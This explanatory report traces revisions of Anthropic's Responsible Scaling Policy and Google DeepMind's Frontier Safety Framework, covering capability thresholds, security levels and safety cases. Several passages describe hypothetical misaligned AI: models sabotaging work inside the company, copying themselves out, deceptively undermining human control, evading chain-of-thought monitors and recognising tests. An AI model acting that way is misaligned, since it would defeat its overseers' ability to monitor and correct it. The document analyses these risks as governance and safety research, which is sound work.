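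Alongside the policy, Anthropic described the defences it was building. It planned to vary access by type of user and to have classifiers screen requests and answers while the model was writing. Slower, more thorough classifiers would check the answers afterwards, possibly with a small model passing anything suspicious to a larger one. The last layer would detect successful jailbreaks and start fixing them. This description is far more concrete than the seven criteria, but Anthropic labelled it non-binding.

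### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic defined the security standard by the attackers it should stop. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights.

| Attackers | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes that use broad techniques without a specific target | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or through compromised insiders |
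| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on undisclosed software flaws |
| Insiders | Anthropic's employees | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised |

The list resembles RAND's SL3. Anthropic named RAND's report among the guidance it would follow where appropriate but did not commit to a RAND level.

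Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers from its security standard because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The safeguard standard therefore depends on a claim about how dangerous the model would be in their hands. The claim is somewhat plausible for CBRN weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from help meant for a science graduate. But it doesn't account for the chance that the state might pass on the stolen copy of the model or lose control of it. The claim is weak for AI research because a state could gain a great deal from automated researchers, which may be why Anthropic expected to need stronger security for that capability.

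Version 2.0 addresses insiders in a footnote, although Anthropic had written in May 2024 that it regarded the compromise of an insider's device as its greatest security risk. It was then introducing a system that required several people to approve access to the model weights and ended that access after a set time. Version 2.0 excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025.

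To satisfy the standard, the company must model the threats, follow and where necessary extend recognised security frameworks, plan audits that include independent tests by expert attackers, and document how models on other companies' platforms are protected. The frameworks must cover physical and digital access, software and hardware supply chains, and monitoring.

Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Around 8% were already in security-related jobs in May 2024, so meeting the estimate did not necessarily require a larger share. The company's non-binding plans were more detailed and included sweeping its offices for listening devices and planting fake model weights to lure intruders.

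### The Safeguards Report and the interim rules

Anthropic writes a Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard. The report documents the measures and argues that they meet the standard. Anthropic compared its documentation process to the safety cases of other high-risk industries. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again make the decision and inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. They must reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

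Before releasing a model, Anthropic must have a good Safeguards Report and confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model does not need ASL-4 safeguards. In October 2024 it had not yet defined the thresholds for those safeguards, but it promised to add them.

If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that are quicker or simpler but give the same level of assurance. For deployment, the company might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or make its monitoring more sensitive. For security, it might keep the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure is adequate, the company must withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem is security. Anthropic considered such steps unlikely.

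A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noticed that the interim measures have no time limit. The commenter read this as letting Anthropic keep a model on the market more or less indefinitely under such measures, with no plan for what to do if the full standard proved unattainable. The 2023 policy had required a detailed review and a change of policy if a released model proved more capable than tests had shown. The duration of interim measures would hardly matter if they gave the same assurance as the full standard, but the same two executives decide whether they do.

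Until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place, Anthropic may not train another model at least as capable as the one that requires it. Once that standard is in place, training may continue even if the Deployment Standard is not ready. This rule depends on keeping the unfinished model away from users, including employees, because the Deployment Standard also covers internal use. The 2023 policy similarly separated containment measures from deployment measures.

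### Objections to the rewrite

The most detailed criticism on LessWrong concerned how Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold. One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the decision now depended on the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan instead of the results of tests chosen beforehand. The commenter added that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models, and that after a year of experience Anthropic should have been able to commit to more, not less.

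Another commenter replied that the first policy had not fully specified its tests either. This commenter also argued that under the new policy, staff must first make the case that a model is below the threshold, and the chief executive can only accept or veto that case. The critic withdrew the claims about pre-specified tests and the Capability Reports, but still thought the conditions had become less objective. In 2023, Anthropic had at least tied its response on autonomy to a figure, 50% of the tasks.

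The reply is probably too generous about the chief executive's power. Anthropic gave the "ultimate determination" to the two executives and did not say that staff could stop a release by refusing to argue for it. The reply is largely right about the old tests, because a fixed test offers limited protection if the company can replace it without revising its policy. Anthropic did this during the first year with its five autonomy tasks, which it had called placeholders, and blamed an ambiguity in the policy's text.

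In the changelog, Anthropic gave its reasons for the greater freedom. Tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or raise alarms far below the level of real concern, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also said it defined safeguards by their results because its understanding of risks and defences was still changing and it wanted to adapt the measures as it learned.

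In a post five months earlier, Anthropic had also given the opposing argument. It had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, because clear commitments help prevent production pressure from loosening the standards. It accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude or arbitrary. The same post proposed outlining safeguards and pairing the outline with a demanding approval process. For security, that process would include detailed lists of controls, a review by disinterested experts and a board vote. Version 2.0 has the outline and some of the process, including independent security tests, but the board only has to be informed of the decision.

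The revision also narrowed the policy's coverage of one danger. The 2023 containment measures covered a model's escape as well as its theft. The new Security Standard protects the weights from "malicious actors", and every attacker it lists is a person or an organisation. Anthropic mentioned a system that subverts its operators' goals as an example of a future risk, and it expected to require an argument about misaligned goals for models that can automate AI research. Below that threshold, no safeguard in version 2.0 specifically addresses a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

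Much now depends on the quality of two reports, so it matters who can check them. Anthropic promised to publish summaries when it released a model, to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to let employees report violations anonymously. It also planned to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. The review would not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether a model was below a threshold or its safeguards were strong enough.

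## Anthropic's later revisions: from matched levels to safety arguments

Anthropic revised its policy seven more times between March 2025 and July 2026. In the two 2025 revisions, it kept the fixed rule that a model at a given capability threshold needs a named safeguard standard. In the February 2026 rewrite, it kept the thresholds but, for future models, replaced the named standards with arguments that a developer should be able to make.

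### Version 2.1: more thresholds, now with numbers

In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold and split its AI research threshold in two.

| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do | Required Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard |
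| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve weapons development in a moderately resourced state programme that has its own experts | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards expected, but not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case about misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard; an affirmative case expected |

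Under Anthropic's working definition, a model would reach the CBRN-4 threshold if it enabled a team with the skills of recent biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The definition covers only biology, although the threshold's name covers all CBRN weapons.

In October 2024 Anthropic had only expected to require an argument about misaligned goals. The split made this requirement firmer, and Anthropic now promised an argument for any model that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, with evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the monitoring around it. Part of what the threshold required was therefore an argument rather than a numbered standard.

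Five months after giving hazards and safeguards separate names, Anthropic made the names look alike again by using numbers that resemble ASL levels. The numbers match the ASL levels only for CBRN weapons. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 Security, and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 Security. There is no CBRN-2 or AI R&D-3. Anthropic did not explain the numbering, and a reader could easily assume that a model at AI R&D-4 needs ASL-4 protections.

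Another change in the same update makes the numbering odder still. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level before developing models at the current one, on the grounds that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The old commitment depended on ASL-4 being the single next level after ASL-3. If a model can reach a biological threshold long before an AI research threshold, or the other way round, there is no single next level to define.

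Anthropic replaced the duty with a promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would specify the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. This shortened the guaranteed notice. Less than two months later, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had described two thresholds beyond ASL-3, but not the ASL-4 measures that it had promised in its 2023 launch announcement to write by then.

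### Version 2.2: which insiders count

Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic had previously promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. It now promised controls against "basic" insider risk, excluding any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic defined these terms by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access is therefore "sophisticated", and the standard no longer has to stop that engineer from stealing the weights. The main text still lists employees among the attackers in scope, but the footnote excludes those best placed to steal the weights.

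Anthropic justified the change with its threat models, its accounts of how a catastrophe might happen. The scenario behind CBRN-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model, so they hardly affected the risk. The scenarios behind AI R&D-4 mostly involve AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

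The argument about CBRN-3 is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could publish the weights and permanently give large numbers of people the model without safeguards. To dismiss this risk, Anthropic would have needed to show that such a leak was improbable, and the small number of possible thieves only partly shows that. The argument about AI R&D-4 is more convincing, but it implies that ASL-3 Security does little to reduce risk at that threshold, so safety there depends mostly on the affirmative case.

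The timing is also open to criticism, because Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It called the change a minor revision. Anthropic may have thought through the threats more carefully as the deadline approached, or it may have adjusted the standard to what it could achieve in time. Its published reasoning is consistent with both explanations. Either way, a standard set in advance constrains a company less if the company can redefine it shortly before having to meet it. The change also moved the standard further from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

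### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report contained much of the argument that Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold.

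Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. In the announcement, Anthropic judged that parts of its original plan had worked: the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. It gave three reasons for changing the plan.

- Tests had left the company in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
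- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that models crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

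Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The first reason supports less of the rewrite than the other two, because under the old rule, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold already led to stricter safeguards. Inconclusive test results made it harder to persuade outsiders, but they did not stop the company from protecting its own models. The third reason is more serious, because a company required to have safeguards it cannot build alone has to stop, whatever its rivals do.

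### One column for the company, another for the industry

Version 3.0 lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The table below paraphrases version 3.4.

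| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What a developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with a basic technical background | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop them | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses; advise policymakers | The same holds for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security close to RAND SL4 |
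| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings: systems with enough trust, access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular reports | The systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research in key fields: replacing or dramatically accelerating large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming and external review | No user, thief or insider gains significant help towards a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves; security again close to SL4 |

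The thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and the table has no row for cyberattacks, which Anthropic had kept under observation in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Anthropic also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The row on misaligned systems covers part of the same concern, but its threshold depends on how people use an AI system as well as on what the system can do, so Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

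Anthropic's own plan and the industry-wide recommendations differ most for novel weapons. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protection for both deployment and security. Under its own plan for the comparable threshold, it now promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied more widely, and security against states has moved to the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations for non-novel weapons and misaligned systems. It states no such expectation for novel weapons.

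The recommended security also depends on politics. Developers would have to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but parties within it would not need to treat each other as threats. An international agreement could therefore lower the security a model needs even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic said it asked for arguments because it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold or which measures would make it safe. It acknowledged the drawback that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. It suggested that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, Anthropic judges its own.

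### What remains of the AI Safety Levels

In a short appendix, Appendix B, Anthropic explains that it still uses the term ASL to distinguish the current levels of protection for existing models. For future models, it found a list of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. "ASL-3" now refers to a set of safeguards that Anthropic already operates and has promised not to weaken, and there is no ASL-4 as the next requirement.

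Appendix B somewhat overstates how rigid the old levels were, because from October 2024 the ASL-3 standards mostly specified results to achieve rather than measures to take. The larger change is that Anthropic no longer has to restrict the model if the safety argument fails, as version 2.2 required. Under version 3.0, it must report the gap between its safeguards and its recommendations, but may still decide to proceed.

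Numbered thresholds have nevertheless returned. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, reports on thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.4 of the policy does not use these names, but they correspond to its rows on non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 replaces CBRN-3 and requires the protections still known as ASL-3. The new numbers only count the thresholds, which removes the false match with the safeguard levels. However, a reader now needs both the system card and the policy to see what each threshold requires.

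### Four updates and two moving thresholds

Anthropic updated version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and two of the thresholds changed substantially.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons originally required a model to give significant help to attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, with weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The revised threshold thus requires less potential damage but a more capable model, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

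In version 3.0, a model reached the automated research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, Anthropic replaced this test with two alternative conditions. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research.

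In version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that pace was ninefold a year, that progress without AI help would since have slowed to threefold, and that AI help restores it to ninefold. One year then brings as much progress as two years would without AI (3 × 3 = 9), which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. It does not satisfy version 3.4, which would also require 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9).

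Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace, even one sustained by AI, might continue without accelerating. The aim is coherent, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of a model's abilities, because the same model could fall on either side depending on how quickly companies bought chips. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

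The other changes concerned oversight. Version 3.2, dated 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the company's risk assessments and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to share those assessments unredacted with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

### Risk Reports and public goals

Version 3.0 replaced the Capability and Safeguards Reports with a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones. In it, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and must explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

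The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to proceed. But if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must now both approve the report, whereas previously they only had to be informed. External review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that outsiders need to assess the risk.

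Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a safety argument used in place of a level. Its chapter on misaligned systems rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute specific claims, which is harder when a company states only that a model meets ASL-3. However, no rule set in advance determines how many weak claims are too many.

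Anthropic publishes goals for future safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public targets, not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to find as many serious jailbreaks internally as all its bug bounty participants did together. The company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared it complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but the company chose the goal, assessed the result itself, and would not have had to hold back a model if it had fallen short.

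### Did Anthropic give up a binding commitment?

The 2026 policy has been criticized mainly for dropping Anthropic's general commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund recount that this commitment appeared in the first policy and lasted until version 2.2.

Anthropic replied that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

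Defenders can add that the old commitment was never absolute. The board could always revise the policy, and a footnote to version 2.1 already allowed Anthropic to lower its Required Safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic also had not yet specified in writing the ASL-4 safeguards it would supposedly have paused for.

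The old promise was thus weaker than many readers may have thought, but the rewrite still changed the default. Under the footnote, the safeguards applied until a careless rival gave Anthropic grounds to lower them. Under Appendix A of the new policy, Anthropic must delay a model only if it has clear evidence that it leads and no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, or the evidence is unclear, the appendix does not require a delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

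Both duties also apply only to models past the automated research threshold, so a model that could replace a leading weapons scientist, but not Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it was always free to pause.

Version 3.4 was still the latest on Anthropic's list in mid-November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, then cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock market listing. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. This evidence is thin because an AI system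 wrote the article from only the headline and opening of the Financial Times report.

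## Google DeepMind: capability levels with separate security and deployment measures

Google DeepMind separated hazards from safeguards in its first framework, in May 2024, five months before Anthropic formally did so. The framework had a list of dangerous capabilities and two scales of protections, one for security and one for deployment, but no rule linking the list to the scales. Google DeepMind added part of that link in February 2025 and has revised it twice since.

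### Version 1.0: seven thresholds and two scales

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To define one, the company traces the main paths by which a model could cause harm in a given field, then works out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. It began with seven CCLs in four fields:

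- Autonomy: the model can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- Biosecurity: the model significantly helps a non-expert to develop known biological threats (one CCL), or helps someone with a PhD or more to develop novel ones (another).
- Cybersecurity: the model fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations (one CCL), or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for instance on critical national infrastructure (another).
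- Machine-learning research: the model significantly accelerates AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (level 1), or fully automates it at a fraction of the cost of human labour (level 2).

*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, an online commentary, contrasts these thresholds for individual capabilities with Anthropic's broader levels. A Gemini model could reach a cybersecurity CCL without any change in how Google classified its biological abilities.

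Google planned to run "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It intended the tests to be easy enough that a model would pass them at least one interval before reaching a critical capability level (CCL). A model that passes might therefore reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

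For the safeguards, Google wrote two scales. The security scale mostly restricts which employees can handle the model weights, and how.

| Security level | Main measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary industry controls, such as multifactor authentication and red-team tests | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models; separation of development models from those in use; a reliable record of each model's origin | SL3 |
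| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can access weights alone, except for business need | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers with access must use tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | SL4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot access the weights at all, even jointly; special hardware shields them during use | SL5 |

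The deployment scale has four steps, which Google described as illustrative.

| Deployment level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | The usual industry safeguards, aimed at the specific capability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2: Safety case with red team validation | A target for robustness, based on a safety case; release only after tests show that the safeguards meet it; some monitoring of internal use; Security Level 2 |
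| 3: Prevention of access | High confidence that nobody can access the capability; Google called the technical means an open research problem |

The three lists are numbered independently, so a model at "Cyber autonomy level 1" does not automatically need Security Level 1 or Deployment Level 1. The only firm link between numbered levels is that Deployment Level 2 includes Security Level 2, which connects two sets of safeguards rather than a hazard to a safeguard.

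### No rule from threshold to safeguard

Google left for future work the plans that would "map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels", which it would write as it understood the risks better. Until then, it would draw up a response plan whenever a model passed the early warning tests, taking into account the test results and how people would use the model. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), says that the plan should weigh benefits as well as risks, because stronger protections might slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available. An outsider who learned that a model had reached the CCL for amateur biology could not have predicted whether Google would choose Security Level 1 or Security Level 4.

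In one passage, Google comes close to an obligation: if a model passed the early warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or take additional steps such as running more precise tests. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google deployed no such model without appropriate deployment safeguards. But without a mapping, Google alone would decide what was appropriate.

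Early critics objected that the document contained no commitments. Google repeatedly described what it aimed to do, including how often it aimed to test, and never used the word "commit". It did not promise to publish test results or to announce that a model had reached a CCL. Critics also noted that nobody can judge whether a threshold is too high without knowing which protections apply below and above it. These objections are largely fair, although the passage on holding back models is firmer than the critics suggest.

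Google called the framework "exploratory" and based on preliminary research. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of existing models, and that the company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. This was a reasonable defence of the framework's limits only while dangerous models were some way off. By August 2025, two Gemini models had reached early-warning values.

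### Version 2.0: a recommended security level for each threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published on 4 February 2025, replaced the company's own security scale with the RAND security levels and recommended a level for each misuse threshold.

| Critical Capability Level | What a model would have to be able to do | Recommended security | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
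| CBRN uplift 1 | Help a poorly resourced actor enough to substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties | SL2 | A leak could be highly damaging, but such actors are unlikely thieves |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations | SL2 | Theft could enable attacks at scale, but defences may also improve |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Reduce the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | SL2 | The same uncertainty about the net harm of theft |
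| Machine Learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | SL3 | A thief could progress to stronger models and other critical capabilities |
| Machine Learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other thresholds |

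Google also widened the biosecurity category to all CBRN weapons but dropped the separate threshold for helping experts develop novel biological threats, without giving a reason. It removed the autonomy threshold too. It explained that a new section on misalignment covered most of the danger from autonomy, and that misuse of a self-replicating model by a thief or customer would call for only SL2 and no extra deployment safeguards.

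Google presented the security levels as the minimum that the whole industry should apply, but said its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. It used RAND's principles about which attackers a system should stop, but not RAND's suggested measures. It also reserved the right to adjust a level. A model might need less security if it was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm, or if the benefits of publishing its weights outweighed the risks.

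For weapons and cyberattacks, Google recommended SL2 security. This was lower than any upgrade on the 2024 scale, where the first step above the status quo corresponded roughly to SL3. Google reported in August 2025 that its security was already in line with SL2. A model that crossed one of these three thresholds would therefore have needed better deployment safeguards but no additional protection against theft, although Google added that its actual security might commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

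### Why AI research receives more security than weapons

Google assigns a lower level of security against theft to a model able to help cause mass casualties than to one that doubles the pace of AI research. It chose the levels by asking who would steal each model and what they could do with it.

The CBRN threshold concerns people with few resources, who would gain the most from the model's help but are poorly equipped to break into Google, so deployment safeguards are their main obstacle. For cyberattacks, Google argued that defenders would also benefit from AI, which makes the net harm of theft uncertain and counts against security measures that slow down research.

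A model that accelerates AI research could help a thief acquire every other dangerous capability in turn. It would also be most useful to organisations with large computing resources, which are more likely to include states and others capable of a serious break-in. Google DeepMind warned in the accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), that the uncontrolled spread of such models could make it much harder for society to adapt to the pace of AI development. The company considered SL4 worth "substantial innovation costs" for a model that could fully automate AI research.

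The argument about AI research is stronger than the argument about weapons, which assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A skilled thief could publish or sell the weights. Google acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging, but its reason for stopping at SL2 addresses only whether poorly resourced actors could steal the model themselves.

### Deployment: from numbered levels to a procedure

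Google also abandoned the four deployment levels. Under version 2.0, it follows the same procedure for every model that reaches a misuse CCL:

1. It develops safeguards against misuse of the capability, such as safety fine-tuning, filters and ways to detect and respond to misuse, and tests how well they hold up.
2. It writes a safety case arguing that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level, given the likelihood and consequences of misuse.
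3. A corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate for each CCL the model has reached. Only then does the model become generally available.
4. After release, the company updates the safety case through red-teaming and new threat models, and strengthens the safeguards if necessary.

The procedure comes from the old Deployment Level 2. Google decided that it should apply to every critical capability and could also cover cases in which the safeguards must prevent access entirely. In 2024, Google could have chosen Deployment Level 1, which required no safety case, for a model past a threshold.

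The change also removed Deployment Level 2's aim of keeping the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount" and its requirement that tests show the safeguards met a target before release. Version 2.0 requires only that a governance body find the safety case adequate. Google fixed in advance that a safety case must exist but left its content and the standard for approving it to judgment. It explained that deployment safeguards are more iterative than security measures and depend more on the capability in question.

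The approval rule covered only general availability, which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Limited releases to selected testers and use by Google's own employees therefore did not require an approved safety case. The approving bodies were internal to Google. For the broader response plans, Google gave as examples its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and its Trust & Compliance Council.

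Google loosened two of the firmer passages from 2024 at the same time. It replaced a testing schedule based on sixfold increases in compute and three-month intervals of fine-tuning with an intention to test "regularly". It also changed the response plan for insufficient safeguards, which "may involve" a hold on deployment or development.

### A threshold that depends on a safeguard

In 2024, Google mentioned misaligned AI only as future work. Version 2.0 has an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, which Google defines as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The section sets two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to plan steps towards a goal.

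A model reaches Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Here, situational awareness means working out and using details of the setting in which the model operates, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. As a safeguard, Google proposed an automated monitor to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, whenever the stakes are high. A model reaches Level 2 if such monitoring can no longer detect the danger or rule it out. Google had no safeguard for Level 2 and described it as a research problem.

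The company planned to rely on two safety cases. It would first argue that a model was incapable of substantially undermining control. Once that argument failed, it would argue that the monitor would catch the model. It would support this second argument with a control evaluation, a red-teaming exercise that tests whether the monitoring works against a model that is trying to misbehave. If both arguments failed, the model would count as having reached Level 2.

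This definition partly undoes the separation of hazards from safeguards, because a better monitor could move a model from Level 2 back to Level 1 without any change to the model. The misuse thresholds describe what a model can do, so better filters do not move a model below them.

### Version 3.0: thresholds based on expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (22 September 2025) redefined most of the thresholds and added one for manipulation. Google kept these definitions in version 3.1 (April 2026) but raised the recommended security for the misuse thresholds.

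| Critical Capability Level | Definition since version 3.0 | Security in 3.0 | Security in 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with the same scale of expected harm | 2 | 2+ |
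| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | 3 |
| ML R&D automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 | 4 |

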